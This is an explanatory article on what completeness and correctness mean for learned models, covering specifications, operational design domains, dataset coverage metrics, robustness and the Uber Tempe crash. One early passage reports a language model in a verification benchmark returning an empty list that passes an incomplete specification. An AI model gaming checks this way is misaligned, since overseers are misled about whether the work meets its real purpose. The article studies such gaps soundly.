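# Completeness and correctness of neural networks: what it means for a learned model to cover its input domain

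## What do completeness and correctness mean for a learned model?

Engineers look for completeness and correctness when deciding whether to trust software. A program is correct if its outputs agree with its specification, a statement of which inputs matter and which outputs are acceptable for each. A specification, a set of tests or a body of data is complete if it contains everything required. Both ideas assume that somebody can write down what the program should do. But a neural network, the kind of program behind large language models and most current image recognition, learns its behaviour from examples, and usually no document states what it should do on every input it may receive. Engineers who want to put networks into cars and aircraft therefore have to work out what completeness and correctness can mean for a learned model.

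Ordinary software can have a complete specification. A sorting routine, for example, takes a list and returns it in order. Its specification has two clauses: no item of the output is smaller than the one before it, and the output contains exactly the items of the input, including repeats. For the list 3, 1, 3, the only correct output is 1, 3, 3. These clauses determine the correct output for every possible list, including lists nobody has ever sorted, and a program is correct if it returns that output every time. Without the second clause, the specification would be incomplete, and a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list would count as correct, because an empty list is never out of order.

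This problem occurs in practice. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) had language models write programs together with machine-checked proofs that the programs meet a formal specification. One task was to sort a list and remove the duplicates. The specification required the output to be ordered, and it required an item to be in the output exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the output. One model wrote a program that returned the empty list. No item is in an empty list or occurs once in it, so both sides of the second requirement are false for every item, which satisfies the requirement, and the proof checker accepted the program. The proof was valid, but the specification did not require every item in the input to appear in the output.

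*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification clause incorrect if it rejects valid behaviour and incomplete if it admits invalid behaviour. In one example, a language model wrote a specification for a routine that swaps upper and lower case. The specification ruled out inputs such as "+", which the routine correctly returns unchanged. For a lower-case letter, it required only that the output be some capital letter, so a routine that turned every "a" into "Q" would have passed. Of almost 15,000 machine-generated specifications that an automatic verifier had accepted, 22.7% placed no condition on the output.

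### A function fitted to examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train one, engineers collect examples, label each with the answer they want, and run an algorithm that gradually adjusts the parameters to bring the network's outputs closer to the labels. The trained network returns an answer for every input of the right format, even if nothing like it occurred among the examples. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, represents the task as a function T from inputs to right answers. For sorting, the two clauses define T. The trained component is another function C between the same two sets, and it should approximate T. C is correct on an input x if C(x) equals T(x) or comes close enough.

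Nobody can write down T for "this image contains a pedestrian". *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) tries, starting from a dictionary definition of a pedestrian as a person going on foot. That leaves out wheelchair users, whom a car must also not hit. The specification therefore changes to "person", but the dictionary entry for "person" leads to "human", and further definitions only lead to more words, never to something a program could test. A clause like those for sorting would have to state which grids of pixel brightness values show a person, including people in raincoats, behind prams and half hidden by a van. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, point to evidence that rules capture such human categories only partly, and that the rest depends on examples. Engineers first turned to machine learning for perception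 because of this difficulty.

Engineers can still specify part of a network's behavior. Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018), in *nn-dependability-kit*, describe a network that chooses which of up to ten detected vehicles a car should follow. The network must never choose an empty slot in the list. This requirement is precise, but it doesn't determine which of the real vehicles is the right one. *VERIFAI* (2019) instead specifies the behavior of the whole system. Engineers can check a requirement such as "The car must not hit anyone" in simulation, though the detector still has no specification of its own.

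*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* argues that the dataset has to count as part of the specification and must therefore meet the usual requirements for specifications, including completeness and correctness. Salay and Czarnecki had earlier rejected the training set as a substitute for a specification because it is necessarily incomplete, whereas a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases. Their logic is right, since a thousand labelled photographs give the correct output for only those thousand cases. The white paper makes the more practical point that, for some functions, engineers have only the examples to work from.

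### Which inputs matter?

Suppose a car's camera produces grey-scale images of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness. The *input space* is every input the network can accept, which here is 256 to the power of 65,536 images, a number with more than 157,000 digits. Nearly all of these images look like television static. The *feasible inputs* are the far smaller set that real situations in the operating domain could produce.

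Deciding where that part ends takes judgement. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) count images taken with a fly on the lens among the inputs expected in normal operation. They put images from a cracked lens in a separate set, for inputs caused by faults elsewhere in the system, and inputs from an attacker in a third.

The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the written description of the conditions under which a system should work. It consists of *operating parameters*, each with an allowed range, rather than pixel values. An ODD might specify daylight only, a dry or wet road, and speeds up to 60 km/h. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) divide an ODD into the list of parameters and the relations among them. For example, a car's tightest possible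 turn depends on its speed. They find some of the ranges evident, but many of the relations almost impossible to state in advance, especially those involving weather. Even a precise ODD of a few lines corresponds to an enormous number of feasible images, because it specifies the rain and the light but not the people, the shop fronts or the shadows.

The last concept is the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the inputs that the system receives in use. Two images can both be feasible and inside the ODD, even if the camera records one every minute and the other once in ten years. Measured accuracy depends on this distribution. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a network that distinguishes cats from dogs and is promised to be 90% accurate. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and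 100 dogs will measure 94%. A tester who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86% and report that the network falls short of the promise, although both tested the same network and calculated correctly. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio at about four cats to three dogs, the figure would be 90.7%.

So correctness comes in different strengths. A network can be correct on one input, on every feasible input inside the ODD, or at a certain rate. Only the rate depends on the profile, so it means little without a stated mix of inputs.

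### Four things that can be complete

"Complete" can describe a specification, an operational design domain (ODD), a dataset or a test set, so it is hard to assess a claim of completeness without knowing which of these it refers to.

The empty-list program exposed an incomplete specification. An ODD is incomplete when it omits a condition that matters or sets a range too narrowly. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, imagine a learned component that works during take-off, with an ODD that allows speeds up to Mach 0.4. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed on take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft, or they missed a requirement that will come to light in service, and the limit should have been about Mach 0.5. Overlooking a parameter entirely causes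 a subtler problem, because some inputs that a fuller description would exclude appear to lie inside the ODD, while some that it would include look like outliers.

A dataset is complete if it contains examples of everything the ODD and the specification require. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) requires coverage of the defined inputs, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances to the data, and lists correctness and representativeness as separate properties. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* also requires coverage of combinations of features. If every cow in a collection of animal pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand, the collection is incomplete, however many cows and camels it has, because a network could tell them apart by learning only the backgrounds.

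A test set is complete if it has a case for everything that needs checking. It can be complete when the training data is not, and the reverse. A complete test set will reveal the failures at night of a network trained only on daytime pictures. But a test set of only daytime pictures can't show how a network performs at night, even if its training data was complete.

Data can only be complete relative to a list of what it should cover. If the operational design domain (ODD) omits snow, the dataset and the test set can both be complete without any snowy images, even though the car may still drive into a snowstorm.

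A further property is *representativeness*, where the data occur in the same proportions as in operation. A set of a hundred images each of sun, rain and fog may be complete for weather but unrepresentative of a year's driving. Wiesbrock says test sets should have both properties and treats them as distinct. But *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* treats representativeness as a requirement for completeness, at least where the data form part of the specification.

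The "complete" in "complete verifier" describes the proving tool. A verifier is a program that tries to prove statements about another program or a network. It is *sound* if everything it proves is true, and *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every question put to it. Settling every question that an incomplete specification raises does not make the specification complete.

### The 2018 proposal

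*Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to turn these ideas into measurements for neural networks. It focuses on automated driving and proposes metrics for four attributes. Robustness is a network's resistance to distorted inputs and to adversarial perturbation, which means small changes designed to fool it. Interpretability is how well people can understand important aspects of what the network has learned. Completeness means that "the data used in training has possibly covered all important scenarios". Correctness means that the network can perform its perception task without errors.

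Cheng and colleagues offer these as informal descriptions and devote most of the paper to the metrics, which include a count of the pairs of driving conditions in the data and a count of patterns of active neurons. The descriptions still matter, because they determine what a high score is evidence for. They treat completeness as a property of the training data and correctness as a property of the network. Yet Cheng and colleagues list the count of driving conditions as a measure of both, although one can compute it from the labelled data without running any network, and the score would be the same for a good detector and a useless one. The count therefore measures, at most, a condition that favours correctness.

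Completeness also depends on which scenarios are listed. A scenario, in this paper, is one choice of value for each operating condition, such as sunny weather, a stone surface and a straight road. In the paper's simplified example, the conditions are weather, road surface and whether the road bends. In a similarly simplified example, the follow-up toolkit from Cheng and colleagues uses weather, day or night, lane, curvature and whether the road is wet. A collection of images taken entirely by day could be complete under the first list but not the second. The word "important" in the definition leaves the choice of conditions to the engineers, and "possibly" allows for omissions.

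"Without errors" is no easier to apply. People who label images will disagree about some of them. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* gives the example of a person walking astride a bicycle, who could be labelled a pedestrian or a cyclist. Some errors are also more serious than others, and the 2018 paper includes a table of penalties for them. Mistaking a pedestrian for empty background has the highest penalty, mistaking a vehicle for background has the next highest, and seeing a pedestrian where there is none has one of the lowest. Such a table is only useful if the network makes errors, and in practice all networks do. According to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary of the international quality standard for AI systems, the standard modifies the usual definition of functional correctness for this reason. If the 2018 definition is read literally, hardly any working perception network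 is correct. To use the definition, one has to add a tolerable error rate, a weight for each kind of error, and an operational profile.

Neither property implies the other. Take a network with a single input, the distance to the car ahead, and a single output, brake or do not brake. The specification is to brake below 30 metres and not otherwise, for distances from 0 to 100 metres. Engineers divide the range into ten *bins* of 10 metres each (a bin is one cell of the grid formed by dividing each operating parameter into intervals) and collect one labelled example from the middle of each, at 5, 15, 25 metres and so on up to 95. Every bin contains an example, so the dataset is complete by this standard. But the label changes somewhere between the examples at 25 and 35 metres, and any switching point between those two fits all ten examples. If training settles on 26, the network gets every example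 right but fails to brake at 28. The toolkit paper warns that a network can behave unexpectedly between training points it classifies correctly, even with no hardware fault or programming mistake.

Suppose the engineers had collected only two examples, at 29 and 31 metres. Eight of the ten bins would be empty, so the dataset would be badly incomplete. But if the network could learn only one switching point, and training put that point halfway between the two examples, the network would switch at 30 metres and be correct at every distance. This would happen because the two examples happen to be equally far from 30 metres and the network has the same form as the rule.

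Finer bins would help the first network because they would narrow the gap in which its one switching point can be misplaced. They are less likely to help a large network, which can have many switching points and could be wrong inside any bin, even close to the example. The value of complete data therefore depends on how the network behaves between its examples, which the definition of completeness does not cover. It was easy to see which of the two braking networks was correct because both could be compared with the rule. A pedestrian detector has no written rule, so it has to be compared with labels that people supply.

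## Where does the right answer for each input come from?

Engineers can look up the right answer for a labelled image, but a pedestrian detector in use receives unlabelled images. To judge its answers for these, engineers need other rules. They might assume that an image almost identical to a labelled one has the same right answer, or require that the answers for successive video frames be consistent. Each rule covers only some inputs.

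### Labels alone

Labels alone do not determine a network's answers for inputs between the labelled examples, as with the switching point in the braking example. They leave far more undetermined in a large network. Chance settles part of this, because training starts from random parameter values.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different networks that score equally well on held-out data, meaning labelled examples from the same source that training did not use. To measure how much depends on chance, they trained the image classifier ResNet-50 fifty times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices. The fifty networks averaged 75.9% accuracy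 on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor guide to how well it handled such distortions compared with the others.

The fall in average accuracy could have had another cause. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks correlated with the label in the training data, so any network that fitted the data well would use them, and all such networks would fail similarly on unmarked skin. Differences in how much the networks fail point to another problem, which is that the labels did not determine how to treat these inputs, so the result depended on the random seed.

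D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random start of their last training stage. The versions' scores varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

The problem also occurs without a new camera. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on medical images, in groups of fifty that differed only in the initial values of the last layer. In the main experiments, only two networks were worse than the best in their group by a statistically significant margin. Yet the diagnosis for an individual image often depended on those initial values. The networks disagreed on 1.2% of the images in one group trained on blood cells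 and on 50% in one trained on breast ultrasound. Larger networks agreed more often where they were also more accurate. On ultrasound, a larger design raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all fifty networks agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On X-rays, neither figure changed much. Some images received the same wrong diagnosis from every network in a group, so agreement among networks doesn't establish that a diagnosis is correct.

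For language models, the evidence is mixed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models trained from different seeds diverge and then slowly converge again late in training, whereas smaller models never reconverge. The models converged less reliably on rare words than on common ones. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) used two small language models, each trained several times with only the seed changed. After further training on facts about invented people, cities and countries, the models had to answer questions that combined two facts learned separately. Across seeds, scores ranged from 21% to 32% for the smaller model and from 30% to 54% for the larger one. The larger model's scores therefore still depended on the seed for a kind of question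 that the training examples did not include, though both models are tiny compared with current commercial ones.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that underspecified cases call for additional information about the task. It adds that a high score under new conditions may be an accident. One source of information is a stress test, which is a set of inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) works out the smallest such test needed to decide between two candidate models. But a test on pixelated photographs can be used to pick the better network only if somebody knows the right answers for those photographs.

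### Local robustness

The usual way to extend a label beyond its own image is to assume that very small changes to the image leave the right answer the same. A network with *local robustness* gives the same output, or nearly the same, for every input within a small distance of a given one. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write this as a formula:

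for every x: if ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ

Here x̂ is the given input, f is the network, the double bars measure distance, and ε and δ are small numbers that the engineer chooses. For a classifier, the condition is usually that the original label keeps the highest score for every x within ε of x̂. The most common measure of distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, an ε of 0.05 allows every pixel to become lighter or darker by up to 5% of the full range. An enormous number of images fall within that limit, and verifiers can sometimes prove the property for all of them.

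The formula doesn't specify the right answer, so a network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image satisfies it. Engineers can fix this by starting from an image that the network classifies correctly, but they then assume that every image within ε deserves the same label. That assumption is safe for a small ε, which covers little of the input domain, but can be false for a large one.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows what happens when a small change to an input changes the right answer. The experiments used handwritten digits and networks with defences against small changes, some of them with proofs of robustness. The researchers altered images so that a human reader would see a different digit but the network would keep its old answer, which was now wrong. The proofs were still valid, because they guaranteed only that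 the answer would stay the same. With enough such images, the researchers could reduce the accuracy of these networks to that of random guessing.

Engineers also cannot require robustness around every input. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove that for any classifier of n-by-n images, in every class but one, a small change can alter the answer for all but a tiny fraction of the images. Measured in pixels, the change needed grows no faster than n, while the image has n² pixels. The theorem concerns the whole input space, nearly all of which looks like static, so the images a camera will actually record might all belong to the tiny fraction it exempts. The theorem therefore does not rule out requiring robustness on those images.

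### Patterns of active neurons

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) use the term "data as specification" for defining correct behaviour only by small neighbourhoods around labelled examples. They object that these neighbourhoods are too small to contain the inputs a network will meet. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 pixel images, the training image nearest to one test image of a 1 was 0.5294 away, so at least one pixel differed by more than half the range from black to white. But the network misread another image, only 0.2 away from that training image, as an 8. Any neighbourhood of the training image in which the network classifies every image as a 1 must therefore have a radius below 0.2, and can't include the test image.

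For every digit, even the two most similar images were well over 0.05 apart, and 0.05 was the largest neighbourhood used in the 2021 annual competition for network verifiers. Geng and colleagues report that neighbourhoods around the training images cover 0% of the test images. This is partly because of how distance is measured. If a digit moves sideways by one pixel, some pixels along its edge switch between black and white, so the distance is close to 1, although a reader would hardly notice the shift.

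Geng and colleagues therefore look for similarity inside the network. For a given image, each neuron is either active, with a positive output, or inactive. An *activation pattern* for a digit lists some neurons that must be active and some that must be inactive, and leaves the rest free. To find the pattern for the digit 1, they ran its training images through the network. They listed a neuron as active if at least 99% of the images activated it, and as inactive if at most 1% did.

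The pattern matched 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1 (84%) and no images of other digits. A verifier then proved that the network classifies every possible input that matches the pattern as a 1. It also proved that no input can match the patterns of two digits at once. The 84% match rate is the highest for any digit. The rate is 71% for 8 and 78% across all ten digits.

The results depend heavily on the threshold. At 100%, 1,124 test images of a 1 followed the pattern for 1, but so did eight images of other digits, and even within 0.2 of the example image the verifier could exclude only two of the nine wrong answers. At 90%, only 126 images of a 1 followed the pattern. Small colour photographs were harder than digits. With a threshold of 90% and a radius of 0.12, the verifier could exclude one particular wrong answer for three of seven photographs.

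The pattern comes from the network under test, which is a bigger gap than the 16% of 1s outside the pattern. If the network has learned to read a certain style of 7 as a 1, its neurons and its answer can share the mistake, and the proof will still succeed. An activation pattern is therefore better evidence that a network is consistent than that it is correct. The paper includes a test image that is labeled 7 but that the pattern assigns to 1. Geng and colleagues take this as a sign that the data are imperfect. They may be right, but only a person looking at the image can confirm that. The proof also covers inputs that don't look like any digit. And since a retrained network has different neurons, it needs a new pattern, whereas the two clauses for sorting apply to any sorting program.

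### Rules that fix part of the behaviour

Some requirements apply even where nobody knows the right answer. A car's video camera takes many frames a second, so a network that detects a pedestrian in one frame should also detect her in the next, unless she has left the view or gone behind something. This rule applies to every video the car might record. If the network breaks it, an engineer knows without a label that at least one of the two outputs is wrong. But the rule only compares outputs with one another, so a network that never detects anyone satisfies it.

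*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues) surveys the kinds of property that researchers have written down. Several are comparisons of this sort. An *invariance* property requires a car detector to give the same answer when the car is in another part of the picture or appears larger. A *monotonicity* property applies where inputs have a natural order. For example, a network that approves one loan applicant should also approve another who earns more and is otherwise alike. A network that refuses every loan satisfies this property, so monotonicity does not guarantee correct decisions. Some fairness properties require similar decisions for similar people. A tester needs at least two runs of the network to find a violation of any of these properties, because each one compares the answers to different inputs.

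Other properties restrict the answer itself for a described set of inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues give an example from a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions, using five measurements such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. If that aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". This rule covers every combination of measurements that fits the description, including those absent from the training data. It rules out one of the five possible answers but doesn't specify which of the other four is right. Companies also write partial specifications, in ordinary prose, when they document how their chatbots should behave.

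Engineers can also base the limits of a requirement on human perception. They could show volunteers road scenes with increasing blur, note where people stop recognising pedestrians, and require the network to keep its answer up to that point. The permitted change would then depend on whether people still see the same thing in the picture, which pixel distance measures poorly. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* attributes to this mismatch the errors in which a network keeps its answer after the right answer has changed. A blur requirement would not cover rain or glare, and it would help little where the network is already wrong on the sharp image.

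For perception tasks, Seshia and colleagues, like *VERIFAI*, suggest specifying the whole system. For automatic emergency braking, they require the distance to every obstacle to stay above a fixed minimum whenever the car is moving. This requirement applies to every situation on the road, including ones nobody imagined, but a detector can miss a pedestrian far from the road without violating it. Seshia and colleagues have derived constraints on a network's inputs from such requirements. They describe these constraints as guidance on where to look for failures, not as a specification of the network.

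### The missing rule in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running automated driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, outside a crosswalk. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct what the software did.

The software predicted each road user's path partly from a goal that depended on the type of road user. A vehicle in a lane, for example, normally had the goal of continuing along it, but a pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal. According to the NTSB report, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could still predict a path across the road from a pedestrian's measured speed, as long as it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

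The software never classified this woman as a pedestrian. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software first classified her as a vehicle. It then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", its class for unknown objects, and changed to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before the impact. With each change, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Its predictions alternated between her staying where she was and travelling along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact, when it could no longer avoid her within its own braking limits.

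All of this happened inside the ODD. Uber allowed testing in Tempe at up to 45 miles per hour, on urban roads, by day or night, and in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The road was dry and the speed limit was 45. The ODD therefore included a situation for which the path prediction had no rule. Uber had not added one, even though its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The company also knew about jaywalkers. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its safety operators to watch for them, and operators told the investigators that they encountered jaywalkers routinely.

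More labelled images of people pushing bicycles might have made the classification more stable, but they would not have given the path prediction its missing goal. A rule that an object must keep its class from one moment to the next needs no labels, and the car's records show several violations of it within about four seconds. The requirement that the car must not hit anyone fully covered this case, but it did not show the designers that the path prediction lacked a goal.

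After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any point, and so that it kept an object's history when the object's class changed. In the company's own simulation of the crash, a later version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. The simulation tested several changes together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the missing goal. The NTSB also found faults outside the path prediction. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. The software was designed to delay emergency braking for one second, and Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted collision avoidance during automated driving.

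### Can better specifications close the gap?

Cordeiro and colleagues think that neural network verification has concentrated on algorithms and neglected specifications. The standard input format for verifiers is so limited that the one-line robustness formula takes a couple of thousand lines for a small image. A deeper difficulty is what they call the *embedding gap*. People state requirements in terms of speeds, switches and pedestrians, whereas a verifier works with lists of numbers, most of which may not correspond to anything real. For example, if a network's input encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, the usual query also covers every value in between, and a reported failure at 0.97 may be meaningless. Cordeiro and colleagues propose a programming language in which engineers state a requirement in human terms and specify how those terms translate into numbers. A compiler then produces the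 queries.

This would help most where the translation is easy to write, as it is for the distance and speed of another aircraft. For a camera image, somebody would have to write down how "a person is standing 20 metres ahead" turns into pixel values, and a language can allow for that translation without supplying it. Some researchers try to supply it by specifying states of the world and adding a mathematical model of the camera. Cordeiro and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the inputs a network will actually encounter usually have no precise mathematical definition.

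Seshia and colleagues consider it "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception. Geng and colleagues add that writing a proper specification over the inputs by hand is no easier than programming a solution directly. For classification, this is because a program that could check whether any proposed label is right for any image could also classify the image, by trying each label until one passes. Nobody would then need to train a network. Sorting is different, because checking that a list is in order doesn't require knowing how to sort it efficiently.

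The pessimists are right about a full specification of "pedestrian", at least until somebody can write such a checking program. But their argument doesn't apply to partial requirements, many of which are easy to state. For example, we can state that pedestrians may cross anywhere without a new language or a definition of a pedestrian in pixels. Uber had prepared its operators for this possibility but had not built it into the software.

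## How much of the operating domain does a dataset cover?

Engineers can't list every situation a car might meet, so they list conditions, such as the weather and the road surface, and check which of them a dataset contains. The car industry already does this for ordinary software with the classification tree method, which Wiesbrock mentions and which helps testers cover a program's inputs systematically. But a dataset can contain every condition and still lack some of the combinations, as with the cows on grass and the camels on sand. Engineers therefore need to count combinations, and their number grows very quickly as conditions are added.

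### Counting pairs

The scenario metric that Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2018 measures how many pairs of condition values a dataset covers. In their example, the weather is sunny, cloudy or rainy, the road surface is stone, mud or tarmac, and the road is straight or curvy, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 scenarios. The metric uses a table for each pair of conditions, with one cell for each pair of values. The table for weather and surface has nine cells, the one for weather and road shape has six, and the one for surface and road shape has six, for a total of 21. Each image fills one cell in each table, and the score is the share of cells filled.

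An image of a straight stone road in the sun fills the cells for sunny and stone, sunny and straight, and stone and straight. An image of a curvy tarmac road in the rain fills three other cells, so the two images together score 6 out of 21, or 29%. (The paper gives the denominator as 2 + 6 + 6, a misprint for 9 + 6 + 6.) A third image, of a curvy mud road under cloud, shares no pair with the first two, so it raises the score to 9 out of 21.

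It may seem odd to count pairs when there are more pairs than scenarios. But each image fills three cells at once, so nine well-chosen images can fill all 21. In this table, each entry is one image:

| | Stone | Mud | Tarmac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | straight | curvy | straight |
| Cloudy | curvy | straight | curvy |
| Rainy | straight | curvy | straight |

Every type of weather appears with every surface, and each row and column contains both road shapes. Eight images would not be enough, because there are nine pairs of weather and surface and each image shows only one.

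### Larger groups of conditions

With three conditions, covering pairs of values instead of full scenarios reduces the number of images needed from 18 to 9. The reduction is far larger when there are many conditions. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) extends the idea to groups of any size, which is usually called *t-way coverage*. For every choice of t conditions, the dataset must contain every combination of their values. With 20 conditions of three values each, there are 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 full scenarios. There are only 190 × 9 = 1,710 pairs of values, because there are 190 ways to choose two conditions and nine pairs of values for each choice. For triples, the number is 1,140 × 27 = 30,780 (the figure in the paper is 10,260, which is 1,140 × 9).

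The number of images needed is smaller still, because one image with 20 labelled conditions covers 190 pairs. Suppose a simulator picks the value of each condition at random for every image. A given pair then has a 1 in 9 chance of appearing in an image, and N images all miss it with probability (8/9)^N. The average number of missing pairs is therefore 1,710 × (8/9)^N, which drops below 1 at N = 64. An average below 1 means that at least one possible collection of 64 images misses no pairs, so 64 is an upper limit on the number needed. For 40 conditions there are 7,020 pairs, about four times as many, but the limit rises only to 76 images because it grows with the logarithm of the number of conditions. Covering all triples of 20 conditions takes at most 274 images.

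Some combinations of conditions can't occur. In a driving example with six conditions, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka excluded cars driving in the second lane of a one-lane road, which left 69 possible pairs of values and 72 possible scenarios. They started with five images. Their program then repeatedly selected the scenario that would cover the most new pairs and generated an image of it with a driving simulator. Six more images covered the remaining pairs. Engineers can also give important values a higher weight, so that pairs containing them need several images.

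Full pair coverage still leaves most scenarios out. The table of nine images above scores 100%, although it has no curvy stone road in the rain. If a detector fails only on that combination, testing it on those nine images will not reveal the failure. Requiring every triple of conditions would catch it, but could still miss failures that need four. How much this matters depends on how many of a network's failures need three or more conditions at once, which neither of the 2018 papers measures. The metric also requires someone to label every image with every condition.

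### Bins for a collision-avoidance system

Engineers first have to divide altitude and speed into bins because, unlike weather, they don't come in categories. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) does this for VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. The researchers, from the German Aerospace Center, wanted a way to meet European guidance that test data should cover the whole operational design domain (ODD).

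VerticalCAS is a convenient example because it has only five inputs and its designers know which output they want for each combination of them. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, computed a table that scores every possible advisory in each situation. They then trained nine networks to imitate the table, reducing storage from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes. The networks choose the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time.

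Stefani and colleagues use the five inputs as the ODD:

| Variable | Range | Bins | Bins after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the intruder | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine advisories | 9 | 1 |

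Their method first groups related parameters. For example, the type and intensity of precipitation could become a single parameter. They skip this step for VerticalCAS because it has so few parameters.

The next step is to look for dependencies between the parameters. Some follow from physics, while others can only be estimated from data. An estimated dependency makes some combinations unlikely, but those combinations stay on the list if even rare ones must be covered. Physical dependencies can rule out combinations altogether, and the two dependencies that matter most for VerticalCAS are physical.

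The third step turns these dependencies into constraints. Two aircraft have a near mid-air collision if they pass within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. If the intruder flies level, the vertical gap can close by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. With τ seconds left, the largest relative altitude that could still end in a near collision is therefore

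h_max(τ) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 53.3 ft/s × τ)

Ten seconds before the closest approach, this limit is 633 feet. With more than about 26 seconds left, it includes the whole altitude range. The other constraint removes encounters in which the own aircraft is moving away from the intruder vertically, either below it and descending or above it and climbing.

The last step before counting is choosing the bins. Parameters should have finer bins where small changes matter more for safety, but Stefani and colleagues use equal bins throughout for this demonstration. Each altitude bin spans 30 feet, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. The full grid has 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations. They reduce it to 192,000 by giving the intruder's vertical rate and the previous advisory one bin each. The intruder's rate was fixed in their simulations, and they argue that the previous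 advisory keeps the advice consistent but does not describe the encounter's geometry. The two constraints then reduce the grid to 76,416 combinations.

The 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations covered 6,455 of the grid's 192,000 combinations (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 that the constraints allow (2.62%). The percentage fell because the constraints removed 60% of all combinations but 69% of those the data covered. This is probably because the simulated aircraft followed the system's advice and so spent much of the time flying away from the intruder. Low coverage is unsurprising because the simulations were not designed for it. The comparison produces a list of the 74,415 missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

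Both percentages would be far lower on the original grid. Since the intruder always flew level, the data can fill only one of the 32 bins for its vertical rate. Even if every covered combination had occurred with all nine previous advisories, the data would cover about 0.1% of the 55,296,000 combinations.

### Did the reduction remove anything dangerous?

For the ODD in their own table, Stefani and colleagues' method excludes some safety-relevant combinations, although they claim it preserves all of them. That ODD lets the intruder climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute. Suppose the intruder is 1,000 feet above the own aircraft with ten seconds left, and descends at the maximum rate while the own aircraft climbs at the maximum rate. The gap closes by 1,067 feet, so the aircraft pass within 67 feet, yet the altitude limit of 633 feet excludes this encounter. Stefani and colleagues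 acknowledge that the limit has to use the sum of both rates if the intruder can also manoeuvre, which would raise it to 1,167 feet. Their claim can therefore apply only to intruders in level flight.

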